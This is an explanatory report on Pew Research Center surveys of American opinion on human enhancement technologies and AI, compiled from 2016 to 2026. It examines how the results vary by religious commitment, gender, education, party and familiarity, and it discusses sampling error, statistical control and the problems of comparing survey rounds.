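# Gender, religion, education, familiarity and party in Cary Funk's Pew surveys on human enhancement and AI

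## What the surveys asked and how they compared groups

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organization that takes no policy positions, ran three large national surveys about human enhancement and artificial intelligence (AI) between 2016 and 2022. Human enhancement means changing healthy people's bodies or equipment to improve their abilities or health. A brain implant, for example, counts as enhancement if it sharpens a healthy person's thinking, but as treatment if it lets a paralyzed person move.

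Cary Funk worked on reports from all three surveys and directed the Center's research on science and society for the later ones. Funk was lead author of the first survey's report, *U.S. Public Wary of Biomedical Technologies to 'Enhance' Human Abilities* (Funk, Kennedy and Sciupac 2016), and a co-author of the second's, *AI and Human Enhancement* (Rainie, Funk, Anderson and Tyson 2022). For *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks 2023), from the third survey, Funk was research director but not an author. *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI* (Pew Research Center 2023) also lists Funk first on its research team, as director.

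### The three rounds and their overall results

All the respondents belong to the American Trends Panel, a group of US adults whom the Center recruits by random sampling and surveys repeatedly. The cumulative response rate, the share of people first approached who end up answering a given survey, was 3% in 2016 and 2021 and 4% in 2022. The Center therefore weights the answers, counting some people more than others, so that the sample matches the adult population on gender, age, education, race, party and other traits. Weighting cannot correct for unmeasured differences, such as a greater curiosity about new technology among people who agree to join a panel.

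The first round surveyed 4,726 adults from March 2 to 28, 2016. They read short descriptions of three possible enhancements for healthy people: gene editing to cut a baby's lifetime risk of serious disease, a brain chip to improve concentration and information processing, and synthetic blood to increase speed, strength and stamina. More people were worried than enthusiastic about each one. Funk and colleagues reported that 68% were very or somewhat worried about gene editing, 69% about brain chips and 63% about synthetic blood. Nearly half (48%) would want gene editing for their own baby, while 32% would want the chip and 35% the blood.

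In the second round, from November 1 to 7, 2021, the Center surveyed 10,260 adults and randomly split them into two groups. One group, of 5,153 people, answered detailed questions about three uses of AI. The other 5,107 answered questions about three enhancements, with robotic exoskeletons (wearable frames that add strength for manual labor) in place of synthetic blood. The 2022 report's findings on religion and these enhancements are therefore based on about 5,100 people. Both groups answered some general questions, including one on AI in daily life, about which 37% were more concerned than excited, 18% were more excited than concerned, and 45% were equally both. Opinions on the six specific technologies varied widely.

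| Widespread use would be (or has been) a… | Good idea for society | Bad idea | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition by police | 46% | 27% | 27% |
| Algorithms to find false information on social media | 38% | 31% | 30% |
| Robotic exoskeletons for manual labor | 33% | 24% | 42% |
| Gene editing to reduce a baby's disease risk | 30% | 30% | 39% |
| Driverless passenger vehicles | 26% | 44% | 29% |
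| Brain chips for faster, more accurate thinking | 13% | 56% | 31% |

Support depended heavily on a technology's purpose. Brain chips came last in the table, yet Rainie and colleagues found that 77% of the same respondents favored implants that would let paralyzed people move. Opinions about enhancement in these surveys are mostly about a particular use and do not carry over to the device in general.

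The third round ran from December 12 to 18, 2022, with 11,004 adults, and covered everyday AI, AI in health care and some emerging uses. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on November 30, so the survey measured opinion at the start of the chatbot era. Kennedy and colleagues found that 38% were more concerned than excited, 15% were more excited than concerned and 46% were equally both, and described this as little change from 2021. On health care, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their own provider relied on AI. The trade magazine Medical Economics reported that 38% expected better health outcomes from AI in diagnosis and treatment and 33% expected worse.

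### How the reports defined groups and questions

The religious commitment index combines three questions. People score high only if they attend services at least weekly, pray at least daily and say religion is very important in their lives. They score low only if they seldom or never attend, seldom or never pray, and say religion is not too important or not at all important. Everyone else is medium, including someone who prays every day but attends twice a month. In the 2021 survey, the medium group had 5,554 of the 10,260 respondents before weighting, so comparing high with low leaves out more than half the sample.

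"Republicans" and "Democrats" also include people who only lean toward each party. The Center first asks people which party they identify with, then asks those who name neither which one they lean toward. In the 2021 figures, 26% of adults called themselves Republicans and another 17% leaned Republican, while 31% called themselves Democrats and another 20% leaned Democratic. Leaners therefore make up about four in ten members of each group.

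The reports use two measures of how well people know a technology. For familiarity, respondents say whether they have heard or read a lot, a little or nothing about it. The AI awareness scale, which appears only in the December 2022 survey, is based on six test questions. In each, respondents picked which of four products or services used AI or answered "not sure." In one question, the correct answer was fitness trackers that analyze exercise and sleep, and the other products were thermometers, at-home COVID-19 tests and pulse oximeters. A high score is six right answers (30% of adults), a medium score is three to five (38%) and a low score is two or fewer (31%).

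Two opinion questions recur in later chapters. In the excited-or-concerned question, respondents say whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Almost half choose "equally both", so one group can have a smaller excited share than another without having a larger concerned share, and it helps to compare both.

In the meddling-with-nature question, respondents choose between two statements about an enhancement, either that people are always trying to better themselves and this is no different, or that "this idea is meddling with nature and crosses a line we should not ..." There is no "not sure" option. In the 2021 survey, 39% said they were not sure whether gene editing was a good or bad idea for society, but only 2% gave no answer to the meddling question, so some of those who chose a statement presumably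 had no firm view.

### Why the rounds are hard to compare

Brain chips and gene editing for babies appeared in both 2016 and 2021, which invites a comparison over time.

| | March 2016 | November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Brain chip: would want it | 32% | 20% |
| Brain chip: meddling with nature | 51% | 63% |
| Brain chip: heard a lot or a little | 38% | 37% |
| Gene editing: would want it for own baby | 48% | 48% |
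| Gene editing: meddling with nature | 46% | 52% |
| Gene editing: heard a lot or a little | 57% | 55% |

The 2016 and 2021 surveys described brain chips differently, which complicates the apparent shift in American opinion against them. The brain-chip chapter of Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* calls the earlier wording "similar though not identical," but the differences are not trivial. According to Pew Research Center's *Survey questionnaire and topline* (2016), respondents that year read that developers intended the implants for people "with some kind of illness or disability," that healthy people might use them later, and that the benefit was "a much improved ability to concentrate and process information." The 2021 description left out both the illness and the word "healthy," and said the chip would let people process information "far more quickly and accurately." The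 2021 question about meddling with nature also asked people to imagine that the chips had become widespread, which the 2016 question did not.

The 2016 survey provides direct evidence that the size of the promised effect changes people's answers. In that survey, 47% called a brain chip an appropriate use of technology if it kept people at their own peak ability, and 30% did if it took them far above any human known to date. The 12-point rise in "meddling" answers could therefore come partly from a description that sounded more drastic and partly from a real change of mind, but we can't tell from the two surveys how much each contributed.

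The survey methods also changed between 2016 and 2021. In 2016, 483 people answered on paper by mail. In 2021 everyone answered online, and Pew Research Center supplied tablets to panelists without internet access. The Center also weighted the 2021 sample to match the population's religious affiliation, which the 2016 report, *U.S. Public Wary of Biomedical Technologies to 'Enhance' Human Abilities*, does not list among its weighting targets.

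None of this undermines a gap between two groups within one round, since both groups answered the same question in the same week or month. But if a gap widens from one round to the next, the new wording may be the cause. Readers can more safely compare the gap's direction across rounds than its size.

### Sampling error

A gap is the difference between two groups' shares giving the same answer, in percentage points. Even if two groups in the population agreed exactly, two samples drawn from them would differ a little by luck. For shares p₁ and p₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the usual 95% margin of error on the gap is

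1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ].

If 22% of one hypothetical group of 5,000 people and 13% of another the same size give some answer, the first term under the root is 0.22 × 0.78 / 5,000, or about 0.000034, and the second is 0.13 × 0.87 / 5,000, or about 0.000023. The root of their sum is roughly 0.0075, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.015. The gap is 9 points, plus or minus 1.5 points.

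That calculation counts every respondent equally. Weighting makes estimates less precise, and the Center's published margins account for this. For the 4,549 men in the 2021 survey, the formula for a simple random sample would give a margin of about 1.5 points either way, but the published margin is 2.5. For the 5,628 women, the two margins are 1.3 and 2.0. If the hypothetical groups lost precision at the same rates, the error on their gap would grow from 1.5 points to about 2.4, still well below 9.

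When groups are smaller, the gap between them must be larger to exceed sampling error. The thresholds below combine the margins of error that Rainie and colleagues published for each group in 2021. They are somewhat cautious, because the published margins apply to shares near 50% and the error is smaller for shares close to 0 or 100%.

| Groups compared (2021 survey) | Smallest gap beyond sampling error, full sample | Same, half sample |
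|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 3.2 points | 4.6 points |
| Republicans and Democrats | 3.2 points | 4.6 points |
| High school or less and postgraduate | 4.2 points | 6.1 points |
| High and low religious commitment | 4.6 points | 6.6 points |

Religious denominations are even harder to compare. Only 285 atheists and 302 agnostics answered the enhancement questions, so the margin of error on each group's own percentage is nearly 10 points. The reports also compare many groups on many questions. Where no real difference exists, about one comparison in twenty will still appear statistically significant at the 95% level by chance, so a gap that recurs across several technologies is more trustworthy than one that appears once.

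### Statistical control

Sampling error can make a gap between groups appear in a survey when none exists in the population. Even a real gap may not be due to the trait that defines the groups, because traits are often correlated. Statistical control means comparing groups while holding other traits constant to see whether the gap remains.

In the 2021 survey, 29% of adults aged 18 to 29 said they would want a brain chip, compared with 17% of those 65 and older. But Pew Research Center found that the youngest and oldest adults were about equally likely to want one after controlling for factors such as religious commitment, education and gender.

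Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how a gap can vanish in this way. Suppose that 30% of less religious people and 10% of more religious people want the chip, regardless of age. Suppose too that three-quarters of the young are less religious but only a quarter of the old. Then 25% of the young want the chip (three-quarters of 30% plus a quarter of 10%), compared with 15% of the old. The raw gap is 10 points, although age makes no difference among people who are equally religious. A statistical model accounts for several traits at once in the same way.

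The Center could have missed a modest effect of age, because the half sample contained only about 440 people under 30, with a margin of error of 7.2 points. The raw gap still matters for forecasting demand, since more young adults than older ones want the chip. A model can also control only for traits that the researchers measured and included. Funk and colleagues ran a similar check on religious commitment in 2016, and the difference remained after they controlled for gender, race and ethnicity, age and education. Those four traits therefore can't fully explain the difference, but an unmeasured trait associated with being religious, such as a general distrust of scientists, could still explain part of it.

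## Religious commitment and human enhancement

In both 2016 and 2021, highly religious Americans objected more than less religious ones to every enhancement in the surveys, and fewer of them wanted it. Gizmodo quoted Funk in 2016 calling religiosity "a key divide" in how people think about these technologies. In the Scientific American article *Americans Are Wary about Body-Enhancement Technologies*, however, Funk wrote that wide religious differences over new technology are "by no means a given." Pew's 2013 survey on slowing aging to add decades to life had found much smaller differences. In a 2014 analysis, religion was strongly connected to opinion on only a handful of some 22 science issues.

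### Gaps between high and low commitment

The table compares people with high and low scores on the religious commitment index. Most of the 2016 figures come from Funk and colleagues, and Bryan County News reported the 28% for gene editing.

| | High, 2016 | Low, 2016 | Gap | High, 2021 | Low, 2021 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene editing: would want it for own baby | 34% | 63% | 29 | 29% | 64% | 35 |
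| Gene editing: meddling with nature | 64% | 28% | 36 | 72% | 36% | 36 |
| Brain chip: would want it | 24% | 44% | 20 | 11% | 32% | 21 |
| Brain chip: no different from other self-improvement | 30% | 62% | 32 | 18% | 49% | 31 |

Views on synthetic blood, which only the 2016 survey covered, followed the same pattern. Six in ten people with high religious commitment called it meddling with nature, while most people with low commitment said it was no different from other ways of bettering oneself. The gap between the two groups in wanting synthetic blood was about the same as for brain chips.

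The gaps between the highly committed and the least committed changed little between 2016 and 2021, although the new wording makes the two rounds hard to compare. The share calling a brain chip "no different" fell by 12 points among the highly committed and 13 points among the least committed. Whether the cause was the more drastic description or a real change of mind, it affected both groups about equally. The gap in wanting gene editing grew by 6 points, which is within sampling error.

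After applying statistical controls, Funk and colleagues reported that highly committed people were "32% more likely" than the least committed to call gene editing meddling in 2016. This more plausibly means 32 percentage points, because they described the remaining difference as strong. On that reading, the controls removed only about 4 of the original 36 points. If the figure is instead a relative increase, a group starting from 28% would reach only 37%, and the controls would have removed most of the gap.

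Opinions of gene editing also varied a lot with religious belief in a non-Pew survey of 1,600 US adults, published in the journal *Science* and covered in The Verge's *Two-thirds of Americans approve of editing human DNA to treat disease* (2017).

When Rainie and colleagues asked in 2021 about the effect on society, 68% of highly religiously committed people called widespread brain chips a bad idea and 7% a good one. The least committed also leaned against them, by 44% to 20%. The highly committed called gene editing a bad idea by 46% to 14%, while the least committed called it a good idea by 43% to 20%. More than a third of each group was unsure about it.

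Only 18% of adults have a high level of religious commitment, according to Pew Research Center's *Highly religious Americans more skeptical of human enhancements* (2022), so they alone can't account for the national majority against brain chips. Among adults with medium commitment, who are more than half the population, 63% called the chips meddling with nature.

Rainie and colleagues also asked about six goals, such as preventing disease or sharpening hearing, without naming any technique. People with high religious commitment were about 15 to 20 points less likely to be excited about them. The heading of an appendix chart reverses this, listing "more religious Americans" among those who "express more excitement." This is almost certainly a mistake for "less religious," since the survey's other comparisons by commitment all match the pattern the chapter describes.

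### Why exoskeletons met less opposition

| November 2021 | High | Medium | Low | Gap, high to low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain chip: meddling with nature | 81% | 63% | 50% | 31 |
| Gene editing: meddling with nature | 72% | 53% | 36% | 36 |
| Exoskeleton: meddling with nature | 48% | 38% | 20% | 28 |
| Brain chip: would want it | 11% | 18% | 32% | 21 |
| Gene editing: would want it for own baby | 29% | 48% | 64% | 35 |
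| Exoskeleton: would want to use it | 36% | 42% | 59% | 23 |

There is only weak evidence that religious and less religious people differ less over a wearable device than over a change inside the body. The exoskeleton has the smallest gap on the meddling question, but that gap is only 3 points smaller than the brain chip's, and its gap in wanting the device is slightly larger than the chip's.

Percentage-point gaps tend to shrink when nearly everyone or nearly no one gives an answer, so odds are a useful second comparison. Among highly committed people, 81% called brain chips meddling and 18% called them no different, or odds of 4.5 to 1. Among the least committed, the split was 50% to 49%, or about 1 to 1. The odds were therefore 4.4 times as high among the highly committed. The same ratio is 4.9 for gene editing and 3.7 for exoskeletons, so by this measure too, opinion differs by religious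 commitment only somewhat less on exoskeletons.

The overall level of objection changed much more between technologies than the gap between the most and least religiously committed did. The share calling exoskeletons meddling was lower than the share saying this about brain chips, by 33 points among the highly committed and 30 points among the least committed.

The exoskeleton needs no surgery and a worker can take it off at the end of a shift, which could explain this. In the 2021 survey, 53% of all adults said a brain chip would be more acceptable without surgery, and 59% if people could turn its effects on and off. But the exoskeleton also had a different purpose, lifting heavy objects at work, and people may mind stronger arms less than faster thinking. To separate these explanations, a survey would have to compare devices with the same purpose, such as an implant and a headset.

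Calling a device "no different" is also weaker than approving of it. The Center's 2022 article on religion reported that 78% of the least religiously committed respondents thought exoskeletons "would be a positive development," but they had only chosen the "no different" statement. Only 59% of the same group wanted to use one.

### Denomination and commitment

White evangelical Protestants stood out in both rounds. In 2016, 77% of them said they would not want a brain chip and 19% said they would, while 58% of atheists and 48% of agnostics wanted one. These are the Center's revised figures from November 2016. The Center had originally relied partly on an earlier panel survey to separate evangelical from mainline Protestants, and a July 2016 article in Christianity Today gives the older figure of 79%. Results by level of commitment do not depend on that classification.

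| Meddling with nature, November 2021 | Brain chips | Gene editing |
|---|---|---|
| White evangelical Protestants | 79% | 72% |
| Black Protestants | 68% | 57% |
| White non-evangelical Protestants | 67% | 54% |
| Catholics | 64% | 51% |
| "Nothing in particular" | 59% | 46% |
| Agnostics | 44% | 32% |
| Atheists | 39% | 28% |

Black Protestants, rather than White evangelicals, were the most likely to call exoskeletons meddling, by 55% to 47%. But only 291 Black Protestants answered these questions, and the margin of error on the difference between the two groups is nearly 10 points, so the 8-point difference could be chance. White evangelicals were more opposed than Black Protestants to brain chips, by 11 points, and to gene editing, by 15, and both differences exceed that margin. The Center had too few Jewish, Muslim, Buddhist or Hindu respondents to report their answers separately, so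 these results describe Christians and people without a religion.

Religious commitment probably explains much of the apparent effect of being evangelical. Among White evangelicals in 2016, 69% of the highly committed called gene editing meddling, compared with 52% of those with medium commitment. Among highly committed Americans of all faiths, the figure was 64%, which is 5 points below highly committed evangelicals, whereas the two evangelical groups differed by 17 points.

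In the Center's 2018 survey on gene editing, identifying as evangelical had no statistically significant effect of its own on approval of any of three uses once analysts took other demographic traits into account, Christianity Today (2018) reported. High religious commitment had a significant effect on approval of all three. The survey may have missed a small effect of evangelical identity, but religious commitment predicts people's views better.

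### Does religious teaching explain the gap?

Funk and colleagues suggested that enhancement raises the question of whether people are going beyond "limits set by God, nature or reason," and Rainie and colleagues repeated the phrase in 2022 to explain why they asked about meddling with nature. Pew Research Center's *Americans wary of using chip implants to boost brain power* (2016) proposed that one factor in religious wariness is that a brain chip raises fundamental questions about what it means to be human. The Center did not test this by measuring respondents' ideas about human nature.

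The best direct evidence comes from people's own words. In 2016 the Center asked the 30% of adults who called gene editing morally unacceptable to explain why. About a third (34%) said it would alter God's plan, and 26% said it would go against nature or cross a line. About one adult in ten therefore objected by mentioning God's plan. *The religious divide on views of technologies that would 'enhance' human beings* reports that some opponents of brain chips invoked the "mark of the beast," a sign associated with Satan in the Book of Revelation.

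These answers show that some people think about enhancement in religious terms, but they can't show that the religious belief came first. A person who already finds the idea disturbing may use familiar religious language to explain the feeling.

Belief in God can also lead people to favor enhancement. In six focus groups that the Center held around the country alongside its 2016 survey, some participants feared that humans would be "playing God," while others argued that God intended people to make the most of their abilities and to better humankind. This second argument was rare in the survey. Christianity Today reported in 2016 that 5% of those who found gene editing morally acceptable gave as their reason that God gave people the brains and tools to do it.

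Funk and colleagues called the major religious traditions' positions on these technologies "still-nascent." A companion essay by David Masci, *Human Enhancement: The Scientific and Ethical Dimensions of Striving for Perfection*, reviewed those positions. Few respondents in 2016 can have been repeating an established teaching about brain chips, which makes it less likely that doctrine was the main cause. They could still have applied older, more general teachings, for instance about the sanctity of life or the dangers of pride.

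Christian Brugger, a professor of moral theology at St. John Vianney Theological Seminary, told the Center that the Catholic Church draws its line "between therapy and enhancement," supporting medical advances but not procedures intended purely to enhance. Yet in 2021 Catholics answered almost exactly as the nation did overall. Among Catholics, 64% called brain chips meddling, compared with 63% of all adults, and 51% said the same of gene editing, compared with 52%.

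Nor does the religious gap disappear when the purpose is treatment. Pew Research Center (2018) asked about three reasons for editing a baby's genes:

| Appropriate use of medical technology, 2018 | High | Medium | Low | Gap, high to low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating a serious disease the baby would have at birth | 57% | 72% | 82% | 25 |
| Reducing the risk of disease over a lifetime | 46% | 58% | 73% | 27 |
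| Making the baby more intelligent | 6% | 18% | 28% | 22 |

People at all three levels of religious commitment distinguished sharply between treating disease and raising intelligence, and the gap between those with high and low commitment was about the same for each use. If the gap came only from an objection to enhancement, it would have been small for treatment and larger for intelligence. Something else must be contributing, perhaps wariness of gene editing itself or of the scientists who would do it.

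Beliefs about embryos are another possible explanation. In 2016, two-thirds of highly committed people said gene editing would be less acceptable to them if it had to be tested on human embryos, compared with 42% of the least committed. This could help explain why, of all the enhancements, gene editing has the widest gap between the two groups in wanting it. But it can't be the whole explanation, because there was also a 26-point gap in 2021 when Rainie and colleagues asked about editing genes to treat a disease that a person already has, which involves no embryo. Of the highly committed, 57% were in favor, compared with 83% of the least committed.

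The question about meddling with nature can't explain the gap between more and less religious respondents, because they gave a moral judgment without the reason for it. The wording doesn't mention God, and half of the least religiously committed respondents and 39% of atheists also said brain chips cross a line. Researchers could test the explanations better by asking the same respondents about embryos, trust in scientists and specific religious beliefs, then checking how much of the gap remained after controlling for each.

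### Religion and AI

The Center published far less about religion and AI. Rainie and colleagues broke down the excited-or-concerned question by gender, age, race and ethnicity, education and party, but not by religion. They had the data to do so, because both halves of the sample answered the question and more than 2,000 people scored at each end of the commitment index. Groups that large would have clearly shown a gap of 20 or 30 points, like those on enhancement.

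The exoskeleton comes closest to providing the missing evidence, because the survey described it as having a built-in AI system. But respondents judged the whole device, so the 28-point gap on the meddling question could reflect their views on strengthening the body, on AI, or on both.

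## Gender, education and familiarity with the technology

In Pew Research Center's published results by gender, men were generally more favorable than women to both human enhancement and AI. Differences by education had no consistent direction. Men had heard more than women about the technologies, and people with more education knew more about everyday AI. But wariness of the unfamiliar doesn't explain most of the difference in opinion by gender or education, because familiarity was only weakly and inconsistently related to opinion in these surveys.

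### Gender gaps in enhancement and AI

In 2016, Funk and colleagues reported that women were more hesitant than men about wanting gene editing, brain chips or synthetic blood, and more negative about their likely effects on society. In 2021, Rainie and colleagues again found men generally more supportive of changes to human abilities. Pew Research Center's *U.S. women more concerned than men about some AI developments* compared men's and women's views on AI in the same survey.

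| November 2021 | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars: good idea for society | 37% | 17% | 20 |
| Driverless cars: would want to ride in one | 46% | 27% | 19 |
| AI that diagnoses medical problems: very or somewhat concerned | 27% | 43% | 16 |
| AI that makes consistently fair decisions: possible to design | 38% | 22% | 16 |
| Brain chips: good idea for society | 20% | 6% | 14 |
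| Technology's effect on society: mostly positive | 54% | 42% | 12 |
| AI in daily life: more excited than concerned | 22% | 13% | 9 |

All of these gaps between men and women are well beyond sampling error. The gap in percentage points is widest for driverless cars, but percentage points understate the difference on brain chips because so few people of either sex approved of them. Men's odds of calling brain chips a good idea were 3.9 times women's, compared with 2.9 times for driverless cars. Men's odds of being more excited than concerned about AI were 1.9 times women's.

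Women were also more likely than men to answer "not sure" when asked whether driverless cars (32% to 25%), police facial recognition (31% to 22%) and algorithms that look for false information (34% to 26%) were good or bad ideas. This uncertainty accounts for some of the gap in approval. For driverless cars it accounts for about 7 of the 20 points, and most of the rest must come from women who called the cars a bad idea. It accounts for more of the gap on fair decisions by AI, 11 of the 16 points, because 46% of women and 35% of men were unsure.

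Pew Research Center found that gender differences in views of AI in general and of technology's effect on society remained after accounting for party, education, and race and ethnicity. The article does not report a similar check for driverless cars, and it does not list familiarity among the traits the analysts held constant.

### Safety and driverless cars

Pew suggested that the gender gap on driverless cars "may be associated with" women's greater doubts about safety. Among men, 49% expected widespread use of driverless cars to reduce traffic deaths and injuries, compared with 30% of women, while 33% of women and 20% of men expected an increase. Women were also more likely than men to say they would be uncomfortable sharing the road with driverless cars (54% to 35%) and to oppose driverless buses (51% to 35%).

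This is plausible, but the survey can't show that the doubts about safety came first. Someone who already dislikes the idea of a driverless car may well predict more accidents. A better check would compare men and women who gave the same accident forecast. If safety explains the gap, they should be about equally willing to ride, but the Center did not publish that comparison.

### Education

In 2016, Funk and colleagues described differences in views on enhancement by education, race, income and age as "at best, only modest." In 2021, education was related to views on all three uses of AI that the survey covered in detail. Pew Research Center's *How Americans think about artificial intelligence* (2022) reported that people with postgraduate degrees were more likely than those with a high school education or less to approve of driverless cars and of algorithms that look for false information,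 but also more likely to call police facial recognition a bad idea. Forty percent of adults without a bachelor's degree were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 32% of those with one.

Highly educated people may be judging each use of the technology separately, or following their party's views, and the parties differ sharply on social media algorithms. General enthusiasm for technology would not produce this pattern, because it would also have made them keener on facial recognition.

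Knowledge of AI, unlike opinion, rises steadily with education. Kennedy and colleagues reported these results from the six-question AI awareness scale:

| December 2022 | All six right | Three to five | Two or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postgraduate degree | 53% | 33% | 14% |
| College degree | 46% | 39% | 15% |
| Some college | 28% | 44% | 27% |
| High school or less | 14% | 35% | 51% |
| Men | 38% | 36% | 26% |
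| Women | 23% | 40% | 37% |

Schooling may not fully explain the education gap, since the gaps by income and internet use are about as wide. Among upper-income adults, 52% got all six questions right, compared with 15% of lower-income adults. Among people who are online almost constantly, 38% did, compared with 6% of those who go online about once a day or less.

People who scored higher on the six questions were slightly more positive about AI, but concern outweighed excitement at every level. Among those who answered all six correctly, 31% were more concerned than excited and 21% were more excited than concerned. The figures were 39% and 14% for medium scorers, and 42% and 12% for low scorers.

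These numbers allow a rough test of whether awareness explains the other gaps. If people with the same score felt the same about AI whatever their education, the difference in scores would make about 39% of people with a high school education or less more concerned than excited, compared with 35% of postgraduates. That is a 4-point gap between the two extremes. The actual gap in 2021 between the broader groups of people with and without a degree was 8 points.

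The result is even clearer for gender. If men and women with the same score were equally excited, about 16% of men and 15% of women would be more excited than concerned, because men score higher. The actual figures in 2021 were 22% and 13%. The calculation combines two surveys taken a year apart, but opinion changed little between them, and no plausible adjustment would raise the predicted gap from 1 point to the actual 9.

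The scale may exaggerate how much less women know than men. Women chose "not sure" more often than men on all six questions, a pattern Kennedy and colleagues noted is also common in surveys about science and politics. If two people each know five answers, the one who guesses the sixth has a one-in-four chance of a perfect score, while the one who chooses "not sure" has none.

### Does familiarity make people more favorable?

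Some results from 2021 fit the common expectation that the public becomes less wary of a new technology as it gets used to it. Among people who had heard of robotic exoskeletons, 48% called them a good idea for society and 23% a bad one, compared with 33% and 24% of all adults. People who had heard a lot about driverless cars were also more likely to approve of them than people who had heard nothing.

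But Pew Research Center found that people who had heard a lot about police use of facial recognition were more likely to call it a bad idea. Among those who had heard a lot about social media algorithms, 40% called them a good idea and 47% a bad one, compared with 38% and 31% of all adults.

| November 2021 | Postgraduates, compared with high school or less | People who had heard a lot |
|---|---|---|
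| Driverless cars | More likely to say good idea | More likely to say good idea than those who had heard nothing |
| Police facial recognition | More likely to say bad idea | More likely to say bad idea than those who had heard nothing |
| Algorithms to find false information | More likely to say good idea | More said bad idea than good |

Views on the algorithms suggest that familiarity doesn't explain the education gap. Postgraduates were more favorable to the algorithms than people with less schooling, but people who had heard a lot about the algorithms leaned against them.

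People who had heard more about a technology seemed more likely to have an opinion on it, good or bad. Over half of those who had heard nothing about the algorithms were unsure whether they were good or bad, compared with no more than 13% of those who had heard a lot. This could help explain why women were unsure more often. In 2021, 83% of women and 93% of men had heard at least a little about driverless cars, and the gaps were similar for police facial recognition (74% and 86%) and the algorithms (70% and 81%).

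Familiarity with driverless cars can't explain most of the gap between men's and women's approval of them. Even if everyone who had heard of the cars approved of them and no one else did, men would lead women by 10 points, the difference in how many had heard of them, which is only half the actual gap of 20. In any realistic case the effect would be much smaller. This calculation leaves out the difference between hearing a lot and hearing a little, which could add to the effect.

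These familiarity figures are also self-reported, and men may overstate what they know. *Gender differences in artificial intelligence* (2025) found that women reported less knowledge of AI than men and more anxiety about it. The Harvard Shorenstein Center's *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026) suggests some caution about such answers. According to IBTimes UK's *Men More Likely to Bluff About AI Knowledge* (2026), the Harvard researchers found that men more often claimed to know of people in AI who did not exist, while the gap in factual knowledge was relatively small.

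Even where people familiar with a technology view it more favorably, the favorable view may have come first. Someone who enjoys gadgets is more likely to read an article about exoskeletons, and someone who thinks social media companies censor people may follow news about their algorithms closely. Either habit would produce the 2021 figures even if no article changed a reader's mind. Researchers could test whether learning about a technology changes opinions by giving information to a random half of a sample, or by questioning the same people before and after they learn about it. The American Trends Panel would suit the second method because it surveys the same people repeatedly.

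Opinions of cosmetic surgery, a familiar enhancement, also make it hard to believe that newness is the main reason for wariness. In a separate survey by Funk and colleagues in spring 2016, only 16% of adults said elective cosmetic surgery brings society more benefits than downsides, and 26% said the reverse. For gene editing of babies, which nobody was yet using as an enhancement, 36% expected more benefits than downsides and 28% expected the reverse.

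McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) reported in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* that the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 51% in August 2024. Chatbots became far more familiar over the same period. AI was also changing, so people in 2024 were not judging quite the same thing as in 2021, but growing familiarity did not reassure the public as a whole.

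### The gender gap among AI experts and chatbot users

Women were more skeptical of AI than men, and the gap was wider among AI experts than among the public. McClain and colleagues surveyed 1,013 experts in the United States, whom they found through lists of authors and presenters at 21 conferences. If women were more skeptical because they knew less about AI, the gap should have been smaller among the experts.

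| 2024 | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: AI will have a positive impact on the US over 20 years | 63% | 36% | 27 |
| Public: same question | 22% | 12% | 10 |
| Experts: more excited than concerned | 53% | 30% | 23 |
| Experts: AI will benefit them personally | 81% | 64% | 17 |

Male experts' odds of expecting a positive impact were about 3 times those of female experts, while men's odds in the public were about twice women's. The difference between experts and the public is therefore not just due to percentages being compressed near zero.

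Experts of both sexes were much more positive than the public, but this does not show that knowledge made them so, because people who think well of AI are more likely to choose a career in it. The gap between male and female experts could also have causes other than gender. The conferences covered ethics and social science as well as technical research and business, and university experts were less confident than those in private companies that firms would develop AI responsibly. If more of the women worked in universities or on ethics, that might explain some of their skepticism. The results are unweighted and describe only the experts who answered.

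Another possibility is that women expect AI to serve them less well. McClain and colleagues found that three-quarters of the experts thought AI's designers considered men's views at least somewhat well, but only 44% thought so of women's. In the 2021 survey, 67% of women and 58% of men said it was extremely or very important that social media companies include people of different genders in designing their algorithms.

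Chatbots provide a second test, because women have nearly caught up with men in using them. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) reported that 50% of men and 47% of women ever used a chatbot in February 2026, compared with 39% and 28% in 2024, when the question was slightly different. The gap in use narrowed from 11 points to 3, but the gap in opinion barely changed. In 2026, 22% of men and 11% of women expected AI to have a positive impact on society over the next 20 years. In 2024, 22% and 12% expected a positive impact on the country.

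In 2026, women were also more pessimistic than men about AI's impact on their own lives. Among women, 33% expected a negative impact and 17% a positive one, compared with 27% and 29% of men. More women (68%) than men (58%) thought AI was advancing too quickly.

Men and women were equally likely to have used chatbots, but men were more familiar with AI. More men than women used chatbots daily (27% to 20%), had heard a lot about AI (55% to 41%) and said chatbots helped their productivity (35% to 25%). In the 2026 survey, trying a chatbot was not enough to close the gap in opinion, but more frequent or more useful experience might narrow it.

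### Attitudes to risk

The most direct test of what causes the gender gap is an experiment by Borwein, Magistro, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Women's Skepticism toward Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed about 3,000 people in the United States and Canada and proposed two reasons: women are more averse to risk in general, and AI puts them at greater risk, for example of losing their jobs.

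The researchers measured risk aversion by offering a hypothetical choice between a certain $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000. Both options are worth the same on average, so choosing the certain sum shows risk aversion. *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*, from The Brighter Side of News, reports that more women than men chose the certain sum. Respondents also rated whether the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits, and the average rating was 4.87 for women and 4.38 for men.

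Women's average score in the study was 11% higher than men's. *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026), from the university news site Northeastern Global News, describes women as "about 11% more likely" to think the risks are greater, but a higher average doesn't show how many more women hold that view. Both averages were slightly below the midpoint of the 0-to-10 scale that the article describes.

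In the experiment, the researchers varied the probability that companies' adoption of AI would create more jobs than it destroyed. When job gains were certain, men and women supported adoption about equally. As the probability fell, women's support fell more sharply than men's. Because the researchers set the probability themselves, it is clear that uncertainty about jobs caused both declines.

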